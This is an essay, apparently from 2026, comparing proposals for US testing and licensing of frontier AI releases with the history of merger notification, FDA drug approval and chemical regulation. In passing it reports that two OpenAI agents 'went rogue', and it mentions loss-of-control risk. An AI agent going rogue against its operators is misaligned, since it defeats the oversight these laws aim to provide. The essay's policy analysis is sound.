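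California comes closest on the first point. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and the bill needed only Governor Newsom's signature to become law. But the milder SB 53 came only after he vetoed SB 1047 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025), so it cannot have caused the stronger bill to fail. The prospect of a milder law may have made the veto easier, but industry opposition is a simpler explanation. Amodei recalls that all the big companies hated SB 1047, and that a veto looked almost certain unless at least one of them was neutral. In July 2024 Anthropic declined to support the bill as written. After amendments that met many of its requests, Anthropic (2024) wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Newsom still vetoed it.

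CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, shows the same pattern. The most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. This suggests that strong laws often could not have passed anyway, at least before the summer's incidents.

Illinois offers some evidence against the view that testing will replace licensing. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the state's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices and passed with broad support. Its drafters modeled it on the California and New York laws, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), so the earlier laws gave another state something to build on. Amodei says that Anthropic helped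 pass SB 315, and that after SB 53 the company also promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. At least one large company therefore did more than defend the law it had adapted to. But Illinois had no weak law of its own that legislators could use as an excuse not to act, and an audit requirement does not give the state power to block a release.

Evidence is mixed for the claim that attention comes in short periods. Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to back a federal AI bill that would override state laws. LawAI reports that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity, so a single alarming model can move a legislator. But the summer's incidents brought more attention within months. If alarming events keep coming, passing a weak law wastes less of an opportunity than the argument that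 testing will replace licensing assumes.

The leaked draft did not keep members of Congress from asking for more, as the three early December proposals for a power to block releases show. But neither the draft nor those proposals have become law, so Congress has not yet shown whether a strong bill could pass or whether a weak statute would hinder it. A better test would be a legislature that already has a weak law and considers a stronger one. California, New York and Illinois are all now in that position. If one of them adds a power to block releases, the view that testing will replace licensing will look weaker. The failure of such a bill because members say the existing law is enough would be direct evidence for that view.

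## The case for stopping at testing, and the case for refusing it

People who reject licensing altogether disagree about testing. Some would pass a testing law and leave it permanently unchanged, while others would refuse even that because they expect it to turn into licensing.

### A permanent adviser

The argument for keeping the government's role permanently advisory is that the government and the developer are suited to different jobs. The government has weapons experts and classified intelligence that no company can match, so it should test what a model can do. The developer built the safeguards and can change them fastest, so it should decide whether to release the model and be responsible for the consequences. Officials also can't demand favors in exchange for allowing a release if they have no power to block it.

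OpenAI adds a practical reason in its June blueprint. It wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model, learns from how people use it, and releases an improved version. The law would specify how much a model must change before it needs another evaluation.

The policy writer Dean Ball makes a related point in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026). Anthropic had launched its Fable model with very tight guardrails, and Ball argues that the company needed to see large numbers of people using the model to learn which limits it could safely relax. Ball discloses that he was about to join OpenAI.

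Instead of a veto, OpenAI proposes published findings, yearly outside audits and legal liability for severe harm. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. Khan points out that the blueprint states liability only as a principle and never defines "severe risk", although several of the duties it proposes depend on that term. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters. A company that causes $500 billion in damage may be unable to pay, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attackers.

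OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab, and it wants CAISI to give policymakers the information they need to make those decisions. But its plan would still let each lab decide on its own releases, and it sets no safety standard that a model could fail. Democratic control would come only if Congress later passed another law.

### How far OpenAI moved in 2026

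In early June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to reject any requirement for federal sign-off before a launch. He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI's tone changed over the summer. In July its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that CAISI could help safety work focus more on preventing harm and rely less on accountability afterwards. He did not explain how CAISI would prevent harm if a developer ignored its advice. Two weeks later Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its approach after two of its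 agents went rogue.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane did not repeat the June condition that CAISI must be ready before testing becomes mandatory, but still presented the blueprint as the path to a federal law. Lehane also wrote that governments should set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop.

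Six days later Lehane said that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, specifically its independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The June blueprint had already asked Congress for such a mandate, so the new step was supporting one in an actual bill.

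That bill also contains a power to stop models. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), government-licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. OpenAI did not endorse that power, but the outside assessments would supply evidence for using it.

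OpenAI changed its position on timing and outside checks but did not ask for a government veto. Lehane writes that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but does not say who would enforce the shared safety bars. If a government enforced them, a developer could fail a government standard, which would be a real departure from the blueprint.

Altman also said OpenAI would not wait for legislation. Under its own commitments, the company now writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs it expects to raise capabilities significantly, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's bipartisan talks that same week. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared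 the talks would let the industry police itself.

### Refusing the test as well

The other group of opponents objects to compelled testing itself. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) argues that government choke points expand. A company cannot earn money from a model until it gets past the choke point, so officials can demand concessions. They might begin by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons, and a later administration could ask the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

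Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then started withholding approval until they found a model's answers politically acceptable, which turned registration into licensing.

The Chinese case shows that regulators can create a veto through their own practice, without legislation. It is weaker evidence about S.5061, because that bill lets a developer that has given access release its model on day 21 even if the NSA objects, and an American company could go to court to defend that right. Loesel was also responding to a reported White House plan that would in effect have required government sign-off, a much stronger requirement than access.

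Loesel prefers an alternative that had appeared two days earlier. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with any model that has materially new capabilities. If CAISI finds a threat to critical systems, it warns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. If the agency's director then decides that a significant incident is likely to occur imminently, an existing federal fund can pay for vulnerability checks and network protection for local governments, businesses and others.

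None of this needs a new statute. Ball and Frazier also doubt that the president could compel testing under existing law. The most likely basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defense. They argue that companies would volunteer because nobody wants to be the lab that skipped federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks. They also see an advantage in a voluntary system being the one most likely to "keep a mandatory one off the table", which is the kind of substitution that critics of weak laws fear.

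Loesel, by contrast, makes the same prediction as people who want testing as a step toward licensing. Both expect government review to grow into control over releases, so evidence of that growth would alarm Loesel and encourage them.

The voluntary alternative came under strain in June. President Trump's executive order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing, but it set up much of what a mandatory system would need, including a government benchmark for models, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Tech Policy Press reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary character a "fiction".

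By late June, Ball was describing the order as a licensing system in practice. The government had forced Fable 5 off the market and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, so delay is expensive and gives officials the leverage Loesel had warned about.

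GPT-5.6 is a better example than Fable of a voluntary scheme turning into control, because the Fable directive relied on export controls, a separate power. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Its cooperation therefore gave it little protection. The government later relented, and Anthropic planned to restore access on 1 July (Moon, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

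These cases weaken the argument for refusing a testing law, because officials gained control over releases without such a law. An opponent of licensing might be safer with a statute that limits what officials can do. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would make its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Ball's own proposals also changed. The June essay recommends private auditors certified by the government. It leaves open whether the largest labs should need a certificate to operate or should get benefits for having one, such as protection from lawsuits. A compulsory certificate would amount to licensing the company, even if no one had to approve each model.

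### Fifty years of merger notification

American merger law is better evidence that a middle course can be stable. Before 1976, companies had no general duty to tell the government about a merger in advance, so the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often had to ask a court to break up companies that had already combined. The case over El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of another pipeline company took 17 years.

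The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals before completing them. The procedure has four steps:

1. The companies file details of the deal and wait, usually for 30 days.
2. If neither agency acts in that time, they may complete it.
3. An agency with doubts can make a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must comply and then usually wait another 30 days.
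4. To block the deal, the agency has to go to court and win an injunction.

Regulators can still challenge a deal after the waiting period ends. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over the purchase in 2020, but lost in November 2025.

The law moved most of the government's merger work to before deals closed and placed a modest burden on most companies. In the year to September 2021, companies reported 3,520 deals and the agencies made 65 second requests, fewer than one for every 50 deals.

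A change in 2001 helps show how much the early warning matters. Congress raised the main size threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million, and reported deals fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002. The end of a merger boom explains part of that drop. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. He found that enforcement against the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and that mergers between competitors became more common among them. The agencies could still have sued over these deals, but they no longer got advance notice.

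Merger notification could have become licensing. An early Senate version of the 1976 law would have frozen a deal automatically when the government sued, but Congress dropped that provision and let judges decide whether to halt a deal. The European Union has reviewed large deals since 1990, and since 1998 it has barred companies from completing them until the European Commission clears them or misses its deadline. One likely reason Congress has not done the same is that American agencies can usually get what they need without a veto, because many companies change or abandon a deal when they face a long court fight. Approving thousands of mostly harmless deals a year would also cost a lot and achieve little.

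### How well merger law fits AI

S.5061 has the first two steps of merger control and lacks the others. In the earlier example, testing a model that can attack water utilities takes 35 days. Under merger-style rules, the NSA could make a second request on day 20, and the company could not release the model the next day. If the test confirmed the danger, the government could ask a judge to keep the model off the market.

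Merger law is therefore a precedent for giving a tester the power to sue, an arrangement closer to the court petition in Anthropic's leaked draft than to a permanently advisory role. The stability of the merger system may depend on that power. Merger agencies have little reason to lobby for a veto because they can already stop the worst deals in court. An AI tester that could not stop a dangerous release would have a strong reason to lobby for a veto.

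Merger agencies also have a settled legal standard. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids deals whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and judges can draw on more than a century of cases. AI law has no comparable standard. The FRONTIER Act would ask verifiers whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but judges have no past cases to help them review the answer.

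A government office would also have far fewer AI releases to examine than the merger agencies have deals, since Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. The workload of approving every case is a good argument against licensing mergers but a much weaker one against licensing AI releases.

The biggest difference from mergers is that some model releases cannot be undone. A court can order merged companies to separate, though slowly and at great expense. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But once a company has published a model's weights, an injunction cannot bring back the copies, so the government would have to win its case before the release.

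## Drugs: from filing in 1938 to proof of efficacy in 1962

American drug law is the most common example of a weak rule that grew into licensing. In the usual telling, a 1938 law made companies file safety data with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency learned from the filings, and in 1962 Congress gave it real power over new drugs. The comparison also appears in the AI debate. *Certified Safe* cites *An FDA for AI*, a paper co-written by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote an 800-page history of the FDA's control of drugs.

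The FDA could block new drugs from 1938, contrary to the usual account, so the American case shows how a weak veto became a strong one. The British case, which began with a committee that had no legal power, is closer to an access-only mandate for AI testing.

### A hundred deaths and a first veto

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections, in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and sold the result as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had not tested the mixture on animals or people, and no law required it to. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, a history of the episode, 105 patients died. The FDA sent out its entire field force to recover the bottles. Its only legal ground for doing so was that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none, according to the FDA historian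 Junod in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*.

A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had by then been stalled in Congress for five years. The public outcry changed the bill's drug provisions and got it passed, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history. Carpenter (2010), in *Reputation and power*, gives more of the credit to the FDA, which had already been asking for the power to approve drugs, and to its allies in Congress. The deaths got limited press coverage until a report co-written by the Department of Agriculture highlighted the case of one young girl, according to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review of Carpenter's book by a former FDA employee.

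Under the 1938 act, a company had to file an application showing that its new drug was safe. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start selling. But the agency could refuse an application that lacked "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". The NSA would have no such power under S.5061.

### What the FDA did with its power

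The 1938 act mentioned only safety, but the FDA soon began to consider whether drugs worked. It reasoned that almost every useful drug harms somebody, so a drug is safe only if its benefits justify the harm. Commissioner Larrick later testified that under a dictionary definition of safety, the agency would have had to take insulin off the market. Seidman quotes this testimony in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* but adds that the FDA could not require applications to include evidence of effectiveness.

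Even this limited approach let officials reject worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes as "unsafe". Before 1938 they had struggled to do so. In one case the FDA seized Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made partly of milk sugar. The seller produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched them with the same customers' death certificates. The court still let Banbar stay on sale because the FDA had not proved that the seller meant to defraud anyone.

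Applications also grew longer. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 73 pages for another in 1948 and 430 pages for a third in 1958. The comparison is rough because the products differed, but all three applications were filed under the same statute.

The FDA recruited trained scientists to read new drug applications. In 1950 it hired Ralph Smith, a pharmacologist who had taught at two universities, to run its new drug branch. In 1960 Smith recruited Frances Kelsey, who had degrees in both medicine and pharmacology. Warsh (2018) describes Kelsey as part of a "new wave" of highly educated government specialists.

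In 1960 the FDA had only 12 or 13 medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them half-time, according to Kelsey's recollections, which the agency has published. Pay was low, and drug companies hired reviewers away. Junod adds that other parts of the government, including the National Institutes of Health, knew more than the FDA about running good clinical trials. The agency had been able to write rules for experimental drugs since 1938, but it did not use that power to regulate clinical trials until 1961. After two decades of filings, the FDA had some skilled people and a good idea of what was wrong with the studies it received, but it was still well short of a modern licensing authority.

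### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey had been at the FDA for a month, and her supervisors gave her the application because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review.

The 60-day limit was less strict than it looked. If a reviewer told the company that its application was incomplete, the application counted as withdrawn, and a new 60 days began when the company resubmitted it, according to an FDA account. Reviewers got a reminder on day 59. Kelsey had heard that a drug was once approved because somebody forgot the deadline.

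All three thalidomide reviewers found problems. The chemist could read German and spotted mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist noticed that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which made their survival at high doses less reassuring. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linking thalidomide to painful nerve damage, and she asked Richardson-Merrell for more evidence of safety. She and her colleagues then asked what months of exposure might do to a fetus, but the company had no study that could answer the question. It was impatient for approval because sedatives sold best around Christmas. A second Christmas was approaching without approval when news came from Europe that the drug was causing severe birth defects.

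The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024) objects to calling Kelsey's conduct heroic, because she never rejected the drug and was only waiting for missing data. That account of events is accurate, but the company could not sell thalidomide while she waited.

Under an access-only mandate with a 60-day wait, Richardson-Merrell would have handed over its data in September 1960, and the FDA would have advised that the evidence was thin. The company could still have put the drug on sale in November, weeks before the letter about nerve damage and about a year before the news about birth defects. The actual law protected Americans because it let Kelsey keep the drug off the market on suspicion, before she could prove it was harmful.

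However, the veto did not cover drugs that companies supplied for research, and Richardson-Merrell used this exemption to send more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to about 1,200 doctors. Some 20,000 patients took them, and no law required the doctors to tell them that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies in the United States as a result, and the FDA counts 17. An AI law would have the same gap if it covered general release but not previews for thousands of selected customers.

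### A failing bill on drug prices

The 1962 law started as an attack on high drug prices. The Federal Trade Commission investigated antibiotic prices in a 1958 report, which Wilkening (2019) describes in *The price of pills*. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, then held long hearings on the drug industry's profits.

Companies defended their prices by pointing to the cost of research, so senators examined that research. Experts testified that properly controlled comparisons of drugs were almost impossible to find. A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that failures were a normal part of research, but complained that companies "market so many of their failures". William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer, later recalled that anyone who had read the applications already knew how poor the science was. The agency had learned what to ask for from the filings since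 1938, but the public did not learn how poor the science was until the Senate investigated.

Even so, the bill, which the FDA had helped draft, was foundering in the summer of 1962. Kefauver's staff then leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post*, which ran it in July. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it eight days later. Kelsey remembered that years of fighting over drug law "suddenly melted away".

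The thalidomide scandal helped the 1962 drug bill pass, but Congress cut some of its provisions. Greene and Podolsky point out in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* that 50 years later, people who wanted access to affordable medicines still faced many of the issues those provisions covered.

### What changed in 1962

The amendments and the regulations that followed them changed each stage of a drug's progress to market:

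1. Before testing a drug on people, a company has to send the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trials. Patients in the trials have to give informed consent.
2. The company has to show that the drug works as well as that it is safe. The proof must come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, which compare patients who get the drug with similar patients who do not.
3. The FDA has to approve the drug before it goes on sale. Silence no longer counts as approval.
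4. Once the drug is on sale, the company has to report serious side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

The third change is the step to licensing, but the second did more to change the industry's research. The words "adequate and well-controlled" came from a last-minute compromise, and Junod cites an account in which the industry's negotiators did not see how much the words mattered. A government lawyer saw at once that the wording "gives us all kinds of power". Congress did not define the terms, so the FDA and outside scientists could decide what a good study was.

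Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Research Council for help, and 30 expert panels began to assess between 3,000 and 4,000 drugs, a figure from the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*. The FDA eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and drug combinations from the market, at least a quarter of those assessed if the two counts are comparable.

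Getting drugs without proof of efficacy off the market was slow. Courts blocked the FDA's first attempts, so it issued rules that denied a company a hearing unless it had results from well-controlled studies. By the end of 1971 the agency had dealt with dozens of hearing requests and found that none justified a hearing. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief".

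Mandatory AI testing may not build up the evidence for a licensing law. Twenty-four years of drug applications contained little good evidence of effectiveness because the law had not required any. The NSA's files under S.5061 might contain just as little on loss of control, which the bill does not clearly require the agency to cover.

### Britain's committee without legal power

Thalidomide was on sale in Britain until December 1961, and no independent body had needed to approve it. In April 1963 the government announced a committee of experts that would advise on whether a company had tested a new drug well enough, once before trials on patients and again before general release. According to Hansard (1963), the record of Parliament, ministers were also preparing legislation but said action should not wait for it. Two members of the group that had proposed the committee dissented, arguing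 that a voluntary scheme would not be enough.

The Committee on Safety of Drugs, led by the physician Sir Derrick Dunlop, had no legal power to stop a company from selling a drug. But manufacturers had agreed to submit their new drugs and accept its decisions, and they kept to the agreement, according to The Spectator's *Living with Drugs*. They also knew that the government would have to legislate if they defied the committee (The Spectator, 1970).

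Britain therefore had a veto by agreement, which is more than OpenAI's blueprint or S.5061 would provide.

A licensing law later replaced the arrangement. In April 1966 the health minister told Parliament that the industry was cooperating fully and that a law would still follow when there was time for one, according to Hansard (1966). Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, which required companies to get a license before selling a drug. The UK government's *Medicines (Committee on Safety of Medicines) Order 1970* then set up a new committee with a basis in law.

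The British case is good evidence that a weak scheme does not always take the place of a strong one. Ministers could easily have used the industry's cooperation as a reason to leave things alone. Some people later thought they should have, and Hartley and Maynard (1982) discussed going back to a voluntary scheme. But the case does not show that the committee caused the law. Before the committee existed, the government had already announced that it intended to legislate. Sponsors of an access-only bill in Congress cannot commit the next Congress to further legislation.

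### The price of a strong veto

Requiring proof of efficacy had drawbacks. American companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active compound) in the five years to 1961, 93 in the next five and 76 in the five after that, according to figures cited in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014).

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had done patients more harm than good. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing many useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen over its first few years as they learned it didn't work. Demand barely fell, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated that the amendments saved Americans about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. Against that, he estimated that Americans lost $300 million to $400 million a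 year because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million.

Peltzman's method assumes that doctors notice when a drug does not work. The 1,000 products that the FDA later removed suggest that many doctors did not. The FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had started before 1962 and that the number of important ones had held steady. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline in his calculations, and he called the FDA's list of important drugs subjective.

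Britain did not require proof of efficacy until 1971, so comparing the two countries helps separate the effect of the American law from other causes. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of six in the United States and by a factor of three in Britain. The decline therefore had other causes too, but the American law probably made it considerably worse. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs on sale in the two countries and concluded that Britain had gained from getting effective drugs sooner, with little extra harm from side effects.

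The FDA at first denied that Americans were missing important drugs. It retracted that claim in 1974, after approving no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one overly suspicious reviewer was to blame. Danzon and Keuffel find that the United States has not lagged behind the main European markets since the 1990s and may lead them.

Congress kept the 1962 requirements throughout. One reason may be that people harmed by a drug can testify about it, while people who would have benefited from a drug that never reached the market seldom know who they are. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in the 1970s that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. Once Congress has created a strong veto, political pressure tends to protect it. This gives opponents of AI licensing a reason to worry about the first step toward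 it, and supporters a reason to be careful about the rules they create.

### Skill or disaster?

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises and scandals. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 both fit this pattern. The simplest explanation is that Congress reacted after people died or were born disabled. Carpenter argues that a capable agency with allies in Congress knew what it wanted and used each disaster to get it.

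By 1962 the FDA had expert staff, long experience with bad studies and a bill it had helped write, but this was not enough, and the bill was still failing. It might have passed eventually, though nothing in the record before July 1962 suggests that it was about to.

Without a bill already pending, a disaster might still have led to a law, but probably a different one. Thalidomide was a safety failure, yet the main new requirement in 1962 concerned effectiveness. The Cato Institute quotes two drug researchers who think the new rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because tests on the usual laboratory rodents and trials of the usual size could have missed the birth defects. Congress required proof of efficacy because Kefauver's hearings and the FDA's experience had put it in the bill before anyone in Congress had heard of thalidomide. A bill was also already pending at the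 time of the 1937 disaster.

Britain had the same disaster but no experienced regulator, and it took six years longer than the United States to pass a licensing law. That fits the idea that a skilled agency helps licensing laws pass sooner, though a change of government and a crowded parliamentary timetable may also have delayed the British law.

The American delay matters as much as the result for the choice now before Congress. The requirement to prove efficacy came 24 years after the 1938 law, and a similar wait for AI licensing would make it worth much less to its advocates.

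The public could see the FDA's skill, which also helped the agency's cause. Carpenter told the *Harvard Gazette* (2010) that Kelsey's refusal was the most vivid event in building the agency's reputation. An AI tester without a veto could not build its reputation this way, because it could not keep a dangerous model off the market.

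## Chemicals: notification in the United States and Europe

Industrial chemicals, such as solvents, flame retardants and the ingredients of plastics, long had much weaker rules than drugs. In both the United States and Europe, a company only had to notify an authority about a new chemical and could go ahead if the authority did not respond. The American system became stricter after 40 years and the European one after 26. Europe required test results with the notice from the start and the United States did not, so comparing the two systems helps show how much the results mattered.

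In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical. The notice covered the chemical's identity, planned uses and expected production volume, along with any test results the company already had. TSCA did not require the company to run any tests. If the EPA took no action within 90 days, production could begin.

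TSCA was still stronger than S.5061, because the EPA could restrict or halt a new chemical. It first had to find that it lacked the information to judge the chemical, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in large amounts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the EPA's reviews led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, about one in nine. In over 1,600 of these cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after the EPA had said it planned restrictions. The power to stop a chemical gave officials some leverage even when they did not use it, though the EPA kept no record of how many withdrawals that power had caused.

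### Needing data to demand data

The EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data and that only about 15 percent included health or safety results. Some tests took over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a company that had not tested its chemical also had no bad results to submit.

Before the EPA could issue a rule requiring tests, it had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and many people or much of the environment might be exposed. Risk was hard to show without the data that the tests were meant to produce. Exposure was also hard to show, because officials needed to know how many people came into contact with the chemical, for how long, and whether they breathed it in or absorbed it through the skin. EPA officials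 told GAO that each rule took between two and ten years to finish.

Officials filled the gap with computer models that predicted a chemical's effects from those of similar molecules. In 1993 the EPA and European authorities compared some of these predictions with the test results that companies had submitted in Europe. The EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but worse at identifying those that break down quickly. A 2001 study by the paint company PPG Industries found the models highly accurate in predicting whether certain chemicals would poison trout, but wrong roughly a quarter of the time about effects on algae growth.

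The EPA defended the models as a way to choose which chemicals to examine more closely, and said they were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. That is a reasonable defense of a screening tool, but the models were weakest on general health effects, where they worked only if someone had already tested a similar chemical. The 1993 check was possible because European law had required companies to run tests.

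The EPA also had trouble sharing what it learned. Companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95 percent of notices, and TSCA generally barred the agency from passing such information to state regulators. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. This suggests many other claims would also have failed if challenged, although the agency picked the ones it thought most doubtful.

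### The chemicals already on the market

About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and their makers did not have to notify the agency. By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of them and had reviewed about 2 percent. In 1998 it looked for public data on six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behavior for 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. Only 7 percent had data on all six measures, and 43 percent had none.

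The EPA turned to voluntary programs instead. One asked companies for basic data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals, and they agreed for all but about 300. A smaller pilot covered 23 chemicals that children were likely to encounter. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007) reports that companies volunteered information on 20 of them. The EPA had by then reached decisions on 11 and wanted more data on five. A company had agreed to provide it for only one of the five, production of two had stopped, and the company responsible for the other two had not decided. The numbers are small, but they suggest that companies may volunteer for a first round of testing and then be reluctant to do a more demanding one.

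In the case of asbestos, even plenty of data was not enough to sustain a ban. The EPA started work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 health studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban.

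TSCA required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. The judges said the agency should have started with the mildest option and worked upward, weighing the costs and benefits of each. The EPA had not calculated the risk under the intermediate options because it believed no exposure was risk-free. The ban survived only for new uses of asbestos and a few products, such as flooring felt and some kinds of paper, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. Rothschild (2024) writes that many people came to regard TSCA as a dead letter after the failed ban.

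The asbestos case suggests that even after a decade of research, an agency can lose in court when judges second-guess how it weighed costs and benefits. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let judges do the same.

### The reform of 2016

In the almost 18 years to 1994, the EPA issued regulations to control only nine chemicals, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act*. The weak law had produced evidence for a stronger one, much of it showing that the existing law did not work. Congress did not act on that evidence until 2016.

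Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, was among the members of Congress who requested GAO's 2005 and 2007 reports, and he repeatedly introduced bills to strengthen TSCA. Congress passed a reform named after him in 2016, three years after his death, with large majorities from both parties. Chemical companies supported it, partly because it also limited state chemical rules. A 2014 spill in West Virginia had contaminated the tap water of about 300,000 people with a chemical that officials knew little about, but no disaster on the scale of thalidomide preceded the reform.

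The Lautenberg Act requires the EPA to make a finding on the risk of each new chemical before production can begin, so a company can no longer proceed just because the agency has said nothing. If the EPA lacks enough information to judge the chemical, it has to issue an order restricting it, which can ban production until the company supplies test results. The EPA can also order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told the agency to evaluate the most worrying existing chemicals by set deadlines. In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

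The new default created a backlog. In 1994 GAO had found that the EPA reviewed new chemicals on time. In 2023 GAO found that the EPA had typically taken 90 days or less on fewer than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. More than half took at least 181 days, according to figures in the National Law Review. The EPA also missed all but one of its later deadlines for the first ten existing chemicals. If the EPA is late reviewing a new chemical, the company can get its fee back but still has to wait.

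Part of the delay comes from harder work, because the EPA now has to reach a conclusion about every chemical. Delay now keeps products off the market, so companies have a strong reason to want a better-funded EPA. Company fees pay for about a quarter of the new chemicals program, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) describes broad agreement that the EPA needs adequate funding and that Congress should renew the fees in some form.

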